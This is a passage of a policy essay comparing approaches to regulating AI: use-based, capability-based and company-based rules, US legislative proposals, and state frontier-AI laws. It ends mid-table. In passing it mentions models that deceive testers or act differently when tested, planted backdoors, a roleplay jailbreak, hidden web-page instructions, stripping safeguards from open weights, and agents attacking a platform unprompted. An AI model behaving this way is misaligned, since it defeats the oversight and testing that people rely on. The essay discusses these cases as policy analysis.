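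Other work gives reasons to doubt that test scores predict how a model will behave in real use. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), changing only the punctuation of a request can significantly change a language model's behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act's accuracy rule, Article 15, suits image recognition but is harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps. A tester can compare an image recognition system's answers with a labelled set of pictures, but there may be no fixed standard for judging an agent.

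Gasser and his co-authors want the law to specify a procedure in which engineers, independent researchers and the people affected meet periodically to ask whom the system harms, how they would recognise a failure and who is entitled to complain about one. Every major test would also expire unless someone showed that it still measured what it should. They do not oppose measurement, and they warn that monitoring after release can deteriorate in the same way as testing before it. Their argument supports revising measurements regularly rather than abandoning them, because a company with a duty to reduce a risk still needs a way to tell whether it has fallen.

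### What a "leash" would require

Coglianese and Crum give the most developed account of what the duties should be. They contrast guardrails, which set fixed limits on a technology, with leashes, which let it move under a person's control. For AI, the leash is management-based regulation, which would require a company to document what its system is for, how it is used and how it could fail. The company would then repeatedly plan, act, check the results and correct its methods. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could review the plan. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside auditor might have asked for more night-time testing before the fatal self-driving crash in Arizona.

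Under one proposal, regulators would decide which AI systems to regulate by first asking whether the law would regulate a human doing the same task. If not, they would ask what the worst outcome of using the AI could be. Poor film recommendations might lead customers to cancel their subscriptions, while pizza-delivery robots might injure people on the road. A company's duties would increase with the danger and take the system's record into account, and in the worst cases a regulator might have to approve the company's plan.

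Coglianese and Crum contrast leashes with guardrails less sharply than their article's title implies. They accept fixed rules where a risk is specific and the right response is clear. For instance, the law could require a chatbot to give the details of a crisis line to anyone who asks it how to harm themselves. By the same reasoning, a trusted test for a dangerous capability would weaken their objection to a fixed rule on that capability.

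### Value choices behind the numbers

The remaining argument would survive even perfect tests. Suppose that 10,000 families apply for a benefit and that 500 of the applications are fraudulent. One tool catches 300 of the frauds and wrongly accuses 100 honest families. Another catches all 500 and wrongly accuses 300. The first makes 200 + 100 mistakes and the second makes 0 + 300, so both have the same accuracy:

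(10,000 − 300) / 10,000 = 97%

A tool that accused nobody would still be 95% accurate. The second tool catches 200 more frauds than the first but also makes 200 more false accusations. Whether that makes it better depends on how bad it is to accuse an honest family, which no engineer can measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) likewise concludes that choosing how to measure the "appropriate" accuracy required by the AI Act involves judgements about which errors and risks are acceptable.

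The argument can be put like this:

1. Setting a standard of accuracy or fairness means deciding whose interests count and how much.
2. In a democracy, such decisions belong to people who answer to the public.
3. When a system's approval depends on a technical score, whoever designs the score makes the decision, and that is often the industry.
4. Therefore lawmakers should settle these questions openly, including whether anyone should use the system at all.

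Andrea Dean of Georgetown University Law Center applies this criticism to a whole style of regulation, performance-based AI governance. Dean's abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dean on Performance-Based AI Governance* (2026), defines it as a model that evaluates and permits systems based on their accuracy, fairness or robustness rather than their "institutional purpose or normative legitimacy". Dean argues that it has three structural faults: it relies on metrics that quickly lose relevance, presents policy questions full of value judgements as technical ones, and shifts regulatory power to industry at the expense of democratic oversight.

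Bans on police use of facial recognition, one of Dean's case studies, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of justification. A city might ban the software because it misidentifies too many people, but that reason disappears when the software improves. If the city's reason is that police should not be able to track everyone in a crowd, better software makes the case for a ban stronger.

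Dean proposes to base regulation on lasting principles, values and rights, and adds a design constraint called AI Independence, under which important systems must not rely on AI. The idea comes from voting systems, which are software-independent if an undetected fault in their software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. To meet Dean's constraint, a benefits office would need to be able to reach and defend its decisions without AI.

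The EU AI Act, another of the case studies, is treated by most commentators as the leading example of the opposite approach. Dean's classification fits Article 15 well, since it lets providers choose their own accuracy metric, which is exactly the transfer of power that Dean objects to. But it fits other parts of the Act badly, because the Act bans social scoring regardless of how accurate the system is, and most of its duties concern how organisations behave.

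Dean's criticism is also weaker against a rule on dangerous capabilities. Few people would want a model to help build a biological weapon, so a law that tests for that ability would not hide a dispute about values. People would disagree about how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it, and Dean's point about who decides would apply to those questions.

### Two camps that reject rules on models

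People with very different aims use the slogan "Regulate uses, not models." Rights advocates want strong duties to apply before anyone uses a system on the public. After the Dutch scandal, Amnesty International called for binding human rights assessments during the design, development, use and evaluation of public-sector algorithms, with a public register and independent oversight. It also wanted compensation for the victims and several bans, including one on using nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them to look for suspects.

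Coglianese and Crum disagree with Amnesty about the proposed ban. They argue that forbidding developers to use racial variables will not end discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from postcodes, and that it may stop developers from checking for the problem. Amnesty's ban also covers proxies such as postcodes, which partly answers the objection, but finding those proxies may require the data that the ban would forbid.

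Some developers and investors reject rules on models because they want less regulation altogether. They would punish people who misuse AI and otherwise leave its makers alone. Ion Stoica (2026), a Berkeley professor who co-founded the data and AI company Databricks, defends a moderate form of this view in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*. He points out that everyone is capable of crime and that the law punishes the act. He argues that what is illegal for a human should be illegal when AI does it or enables it, and that "regulation should not reach beyond that boundary". Like Dean, Stoica faults the AI Act for relying on measured performance, but his objection is that the Act concentrates on checks before sale and pays too little attention to what systems do afterwards.

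Stoica's own proposals go beyond the boundary. They include continuous independent assessment of how systems behave, obligations that grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and legal protection for companies that monitor in good faith and disclose incidents. Companies would have to submit to assessment even if they had done nothing illegal. The comparison with people can also support restrictions imposed before anyone is harmed, since, as Stoica notes, society requires baseline qualifications of drivers and doctors.

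In the Dutch case, a law that only punished illegal acts would have left the parents to discover for themselves that the model had used their nationality against them, although the authorities kept its workings hidden for years. The duties that Amnesty wants would have given the parents that information earlier. They would also apply to many organisations whose systems harm nobody, and developers object to that burden.

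Narayanan and Kapoor belong to neither camp. They oppose requiring licences to build models because they think a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this concern, and not only self-interest, motivated many opponents of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. But they support transparency requirements, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which go well beyond punishing misuse.

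### Paperwork and hidden defects

Critics of governance duties say that vague ones produce paperwork. A company told to manage its risks "appropriately" can hire consultants and write policies without changing what it does. Coglianese and Crum expect firms to "go through the motions" wherever regulators fail to watch them. They propose audits, backed by a right to information about how the company trained and runs its models. But an auditor who must judge whether a plan is good enough, and not just whether it exists, needs a standard. For the most dangerous systems, that standard will have to include what the model can do, so the auditor faces the measurement problem that governance rules were supposed to avoid.

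A more damaging objection is that an employer that buys access to a model cannot inspect its training data or retrain it, and so is poorly placed to deal with defects that arise in training. If the model has learned to deceive its testers, or if someone has planted a hidden flaw in it, thousands of deployers could all follow every rule on human oversight and still miss the problem. The developer is in a much better position to find the defect, and needs to fix it only once. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

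Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem for developers to address during training and after release. They also expect organisations to trust AI gradually. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them "as quickly as possible", the owner would stop using it long before giving it a more important task. This approach works for systems that fail visibly, but less well for a model that can tell when the stakes are low or when someone is testing it, because its good behaviour on small tasks is then poor evidence of what it will do on large ones.

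The objection refutes the view that only users should have duties. Governance-based regulation can meet the objection, because the law can also require developers to look for defects, keep records and warn their customers, as the AI Act does. But such a law must define which developers it covers. Intended use can't determine this for a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know most of the uses in advance.

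## The case for rules based on capability

A law that cannot select developers by the intended use of their models can instead select them by what the models might be able to do. This position comes largely from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some worked for firms the rules would cover.

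They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They say "could" because many of the duties they propose would apply before anyone had tested the model. They suggest that, in practice, regulators should assume the next generation of leading models qualifies. A regulator might start with models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which was probably more than any model had used at the time. They concede that their definition is too imprecise for a statute.

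The definition leaves out narrow tools, even deadly ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it listed more than 40,000 candidate molecules. More targeted laws can deal with such tools, because anyone who builds one for that purpose either intends the harm or ought to foresee it. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may have neither intended nor noticed its most dangerous ability.

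### Three problems with powerful models

Anderljung and colleagues worry most that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's average error tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but its success at a particular task can jump. This may be partly because gains on each step of a task compound. Suppose an attack on a network takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time will complete 0.7^10, or about 3%, of its attacks. At 90% per step it will complete 35%, and at 97% it will complete 74%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps reflect a sudden change in the model or only the way testers score it, but the risk to the network is the same in both cases.

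People also discover abilities after a model's release. Researchers had used GPT-3 widely for nine months before they found how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024), an essay that shares the white paper's title. Customers can also train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software. A test on release day may therefore understate what the model will do a year later.

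The second problem described in the white paper is that developers cannot reliably make a released model safe. They can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. In April 2023, one user got ChatGPT to explain how to make napalm by asking it to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story.

Models also spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights, or parameters, of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study that put the cost at under $200 for one Meta model.

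Anderljung and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the harm in a model's output may depend almost entirely on context the developer can't see, and that companies that make synthetic DNA should screen their orders. The two sides disagree about what to do when a model will spread and its safeguards will sometimes fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on resilience, but Anderljung and colleagues conclude that someone must examine the model before release, because nobody can recall it afterwards. Rules for deployers such as hospitals, banks and police forces would not cover criminals, who don't register as deployers.

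They consider several ways to enforce safety standards, the strictest being a licence. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval a new drug needs before sale, and a licence to develop one would resemble the special certificate American law requires for testing an experimental aircraft. They think a development licence may be necessary because thieves can steal a model before release and its developer may already be using it internally. But they considered licensing excessive for the models of 2023. For the riskiest later systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggest a "safety case", in which the company bears the burden of proving to a regulator that the system is safe enough.

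### From threat to release decision

A capability threshold turns this argument into a procedure. The following example uses invented figures.

The procedure starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what harm and what stops them now. Suppose a gang of extortionists wants to break into hospitals that all run the same patient-records software. The gang knows how to collect a ransom, but none of its members can find an unknown flaw in well-maintained software and write a program that exploits it. Few people have that skill, which protects the hospitals.

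The threshold is the level of ability that would remove this protection. A developer or regulator might set it at a 50% chance of producing a working attack on such software, without expert help, for $10,000 of computing.

Testers then evaluate the model. They put it on an isolated network with copies of similar programs and count how often it produces a working attack. They switch off its refusals, because they want to know what a thief or a determined user could get out of it. If each attempt costs $200, the gang can afford 50. Where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success is:

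1 − (1 − p)^50

The developer's previous model succeeded in 1% of attempts, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts was 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, which is below the threshold. The new model succeeds in 5% of attempts, so its chance is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, which is above the threshold. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the model keeps failing for the same reason, 50 attempts are little better than one, so the testers need many different programs as well as many attempts.

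A model that crosses the threshold requires stronger safeguards. The developer might train it to refuse requests for attacks, close accounts that repeatedly make such requests, give security teams access first, and guard the weights against theft. Testers then try to get the protected model to produce attacks. If one attempt in a thousand now succeeds, the gang's chance of at least one success in 50 attempts falls to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%.

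Whoever decides on release must judge whether 5% is acceptable, given how useful the model would be to the hospitals' own security teams. They might allow general release, restrict the model to vetted customers or hold it back. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the decision must be based on the 92% instead, because anyone could then remove the safeguards.

A company can do all this under its own safety framework, and signatories to the AI Act's Code of Practice already agree to do something similar. A law must also specify who sets the threshold, who runs the test and who can stop the release. It would depend on the test results, and whether tests are reliable enough for that is a separate dispute.

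### Mythos Preview and HAWK

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet seem to have abilities this dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that today's models do. His main evidence is the company's own Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic restricted that model in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In June, it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). As in the hospital example, a model too dangerous to release without safeguards became acceptable with them, in the developer's judgement.

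A company that calls its product too powerful to release is also advertising it, so outside evidence is more reliable than the company's own claims. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The gang in the example needs both skills. A model that can only exploit known flaws still threatens hospitals that are slow to repair them, but they can protect themselves by repairing the flaws faster.

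The attack on HAWK is clearer evidence that a model can find what experts have missed. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so an attack that took 2^128 steps, for example, would now take 2^64. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the trade site PostQuantum.com.

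Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no harm and may have prevented some. A similar flaw in a scheme that banks already relied on would have been valuable to a thief. A model's capabilities, and who gets to use it first, can therefore change the risk before anyone has chosen an application for it. This supports a capability rule for cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence about biological weapons, where Amodei himself writes only that the risks "may soon follow".

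### Three proposals for the United States

In June 2026 the White House set up a formally voluntary review of models before release, though the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says it was backed by the threat of export controls. That summer Anthropic, OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) each proposed something more permanent.

Anthropic's framework covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would also engage an independent evaluator, which would examine the models and safeguards and publish its own assessment.

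Under one of Anthropic's options for enforcement, a government agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to seek these remedies in court. They could also require it to rely on the evaluator's finding about the risk rather than its own view.

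Amodei compares this plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. If a model fails, he wants its release "blocked or reversed". The framework is looser than the FAA's process, because none of the remedies it lists requires approval before a model's release. Developers also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may seek out lenient ones, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

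OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. Once CAISI had enough expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, so Congress could weaken the requirement by underfunding the agency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that most of what the plan needs to work "has yet to be built", and that policymakers must do much of that work.

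ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* gives government the most power. Officials would set minimum standards for every covered developer's safety framework, which would have to include the thresholds at which the developer must act and the conditions for stopping. Officials could never lower a standard once they had set it. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the company's practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. If the standards had not kept up with a danger, named senior officials could order a company to halt development or recall a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

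| Proposal | Developers covered | Who tests | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 10^25 FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | Left to legislators, with options from fines to restrictions on use |
| OpenAI | The most capable models, with no figure given | CAISI | None |
| ARI | At least 10^26 FLOP, and at least $100 million a year on training | Government examiners, perhaps later with accredited private firms | Emergency orders, subject to a court |

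Suppose the developer in the hospital example wanted to release its new model with weak safeguards. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would warn against the release, but the company could go ahead if it published the warning. Under Anthropic's plan, the agency could penalise the company or restrict the model once the evaluator had found the risk significant. Under ARI's plan, the company's own framework would have to require a halt, and an official could order one if the company ignored the framework.

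The plans also cover different companies. Anthropic's plan would cover a large developer with a model trained on 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but ARI's would not. ARI's would cover a start-up that spent $200 million training a model above 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic's would cover that start-up only if its revenue or total research spending was much larger.

Both companies would benefit from parts of their proposals. OpenAI would keep the final decision on its releases, and a single federal law would replace the state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept government power over its products, but it already has staff who run such tests, and a new competitor might not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. ARI sells no models, though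 in his June essay Amodei thanks Brad Carson, who has been ARI's president, for comments on drafts.

### A limit on speed

These plans all depend on whether a model is too dangerous at a given moment. A different kind of capability rule would limit how quickly models improve. The 2023 white paper suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability from one model to the next. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

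In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development now. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same tendency to misbehave could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Developers do not know how to remove this tendency quickly, so he wants to hold back capability while they work on it.

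His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argues that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

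In November, Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help improve future ones. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he also wants government to be able to block the training and internal use of models, as well as their release. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law.

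Critics ask who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve its lead. Amodei wants the limits set in law and says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. But Anthropic has not always accepted the outside scrutiny he calls for. Three days before the September essay, Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

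Amodei's plan also overlaps with existing law. Since August 2025, European law has required developers to do much of what the September essay describes, as Constantin (2026) observes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, although the essay does not mention Europe. But Article 55 of the AI Act sets no speed limit and does not require a company to give evaluators desks in its offices.

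### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California came close to enacting a capability-based law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, but developers would not have needed a licence or advance approval to release a model.

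Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and his veto message gave two main objections to its scope. First, he wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, he objected that it imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

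The two objections support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is to measure danger more directly than by cost, which would make the law more capability-based. If the danger depends on the setting in which a model is used, the remedy is use-based rules like the AI Act's for high-risk systems.

Supporters of capability rules can largely accept the objection about size. Anderljung and Korinek call compute a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Anthropic and ARI both expect developers to need less compute over time to reach the same ability, and both suggest moving towards thresholds based on capability. Until someone has a workable test of capability, regulators can at least use compute to decide where to look first. But Newsom was right that a law covering only models trained with a lot of compute will miss a dangerous small model.

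His objection about setting is weaker against the harms that SB 1047 addressed. The extortionists in the hospital example would use the model at home, outside any regulated setting, and the hospital would learn of it only after losing its records. The complaint about basic functions also overstates the burden, because the developer would assess the model as a whole, not separately for each customer who used it to summarise a meeting. The objection is much stronger for discrimination in hiring or benefits, which the bill did not try to prevent.

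Amodei had doubts about SB 1047. He recalls that fixed lists of safety requirements tend to go wrong, and that requirements of little value could take up 95% of a company's compliance effort while the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Companies can revise a voluntary framework more easily than legislators can revise a statute, although some companies have used that freedom to drop commitments. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in 2025, including California's SB 53, and called for binding tests only after Mythos Preview. Amodei's worry still applies to the four risks in Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic calls for an agency to review the criteria for coverage every year and expects the list of risks to change.

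### Who would get a licence

Opponents of licensing argue that it protects the companies that can afford it. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for its generic competitors and makes it too costly for them to reach the market.

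Amodei replied, according to Fortune, that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies. Anthropic's framework partly supports him. It would place no duties on a start-up that earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research, however capable its model. That protects small competitors, but it also means the most dangerous model could come from a company the rules do not cover.

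Supporters of licensing have acknowledged from the start that regulation can strengthen incumbents. Anderljung and colleagues warn of this and say that those who design the rules should actively work against it. They also fear that regulators who know less than the industry will come to depend on it, and suggest waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw. Anderljung and Korinek propose that governments subsidise smaller developers and use competition law against any company that abuses its market power.

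Subsidies would not help developers that publish their weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can pass a test by adding safeguards, as in the hospital example, where safeguards cut the gang's chance of success from 92% to 5%. An open developer's safeguards do little to reduce the risk, because users can remove them. A rule based on the remaining risk could therefore stop the open model's release while allowing a closed competitor to sell an equally capable one. Anderljung and colleagues accept that outcome for the most dangerous models, though they regard open release as a public good in most other cases. Much of the harm would fall on researchers and small firms that depend on open models.

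## The case for regulating large developers as companies

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the companies that build frontier AI, whereas most capability-based proposals apply to models one at a time. They would have the law cover a developer based on a feature such as its spending, and address the developer's risky activities as a whole. Their proposal leaves out narrow tools, such as software that processes insurance claims, so it would not have covered the Dutch benefits model.

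### Why not the model or its use

Ball and Ramakrishnan regard training compute as a poor proxy for what a model can do, and they expect it to become a worse one. They think it would also be a mistake to apply the law only to models with a specified dangerous ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network, because a main purpose of regulation, in their view, is to help establish which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Researchers still disagree about both questions, and a law that applies only after somebody has shown a model to be dangerous does little to produce the evidence needed to settle them.

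Such a law would also reward developers for not testing their models. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One pays for thorough tests, discovers that its model can break into hospital computer systems, and so comes under the law. The other runs no tests and stays outside it. Discouraging this research would be especially harmful because the public relies heavily on it to learn what developers' models can do. A trigger based on spending would cover both companies, whatever they knew about their models.

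That solves only part of the problem. A company covered by the law can still have a reason not to look for dangers, because it may have to report what it finds or delay a release. The law therefore has to require testing. Most capability-based proposals already avoid the perverse incentive by using compute to decide who must test, but this relies on a proxy that Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based triggers because some of the worst defects arise in training, where users can neither see nor fix them. It makes little sense, for example, to put users in charge of preventing an AI system that might blackmail them from doing so. Legislators would also have to predict the main risks of every important use. And because use-based rules apply to so many organisations, they can cost more than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709,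 to illustrate this danger.

### Risks that belong to no single model

Some of the dangers of frontier AI come from how the company conducts itself. A developer might discover a training method so effective that any government that stole it could build very powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. Rules on how the developer handles its models would not cover any of these cases.

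Other dangers come from combining models. Developers can split a complex task among dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel. If each is a copy of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the group stays below a threshold of 10^26, because copying a model adds nothing to its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. Together they could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

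These examples support duties that cover the whole company more than they support a trigger based on the company. The AI Act's Code of Practice applies because of a model's capabilities, yet it requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk among their managers and staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could similarly apply to any developer that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate everything risky that the developer does. They call this a possible "intermediate step" towards a trigger based fully on the company. Such a law would still miss a developer that relied entirely on small models.

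### Banks and drugs

American law regulates medicines product by product, but it regulates banks largely as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to when the risk can change. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker normally does little that could make it more dangerous, and drug development changes slowly. A bank offers its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

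Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking. Hundreds of millions of people and organisations may depend on one system while its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for weaknesses. An attacker might use prompts to bypass the model's safeguards, hide instructions for it in a web page, or plant material in its training data that makes it malfunction later. Any of these could cause failures across the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that safety is usually a property of the model. They conclude that somebody must monitor the system continuously, and that the developer usually controls it.

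The comparison works less well for developers that publish their models' weights, because their decision to release a model matters more than anything they do afterwards. In that respect, an open model is more like a drug that has left the factory, except that users can alter it.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample statutory wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that a law could count spending on compute alone. Because planned spending counts, the duties could begin before the company had trained anything.

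A legislator can understand a budget more easily than a training method, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a government with few technical experts concentrate on those firms.

Regulating developers as companies would also avoid the need to define a "new" model. A law that requires a safety report for every new model needs that definition, but "new" is hard to define when developers constantly retrain, combine and add tools to the models they have. Under an entity-based law, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability or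 risk substantially, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, for instance by giving three of them $500 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic. Banking law, for example, has tests for whether companies are under common control. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier.

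### What the states enacted

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both combine a compute trigger with a revenue trigger. The compute trigger covers companies that build frontier models, and the revenue trigger limits the full duties to the larger ones. This resembles the hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, though New York's legislature passed its bill a month before their paper appeared.

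| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the full duties | A model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | A model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers | The same, without the whistleblower protections |
| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure |
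| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois approved a third law, SB 315, in 2026. It has the same core duties, according to CSIS, but it also requires outside evaluation. New York's legislators dropped the same requirement from their bill after fierce opposition, and California's added it in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. This is the clearest difference among the three laws, because a developer can comply with the New York and California laws without anyone outside the company checking its work.

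All three laws follow Ball and Ramakrishnan in regulating the developer's procedures, but they count what a company earns, while the paper's sample wording counts what it spends on research. They are also narrower than the European rules. CSIS notes that the American bills define catastrophe by high thresholds, such as 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU includes violations of rights and environmental harm.

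### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of a national law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Much of the draft concerns subjects other than frontier AI, including education, job losses and cybersecurity. Its frontier AI rules would cover developers that had trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would count as "large", the same threshold as in California and New York.

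The draft would introduce independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers. They would audit whether a developer had complied with the law and assess whether its safety framework and safeguards were adequate. The draft would also establish CAISI, the federal testing body, in statute.

In return, the states would lose some power. The draft would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could displace all three of the state laws on frontier developers. LawAI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give the federal government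 somewhat stronger powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill based on the draft's frontier provisions (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers and adds duties at each one. It counts revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliated companies, which prevents developers from lowering their totals by dividing a budget among subsidiaries.

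| Tier | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
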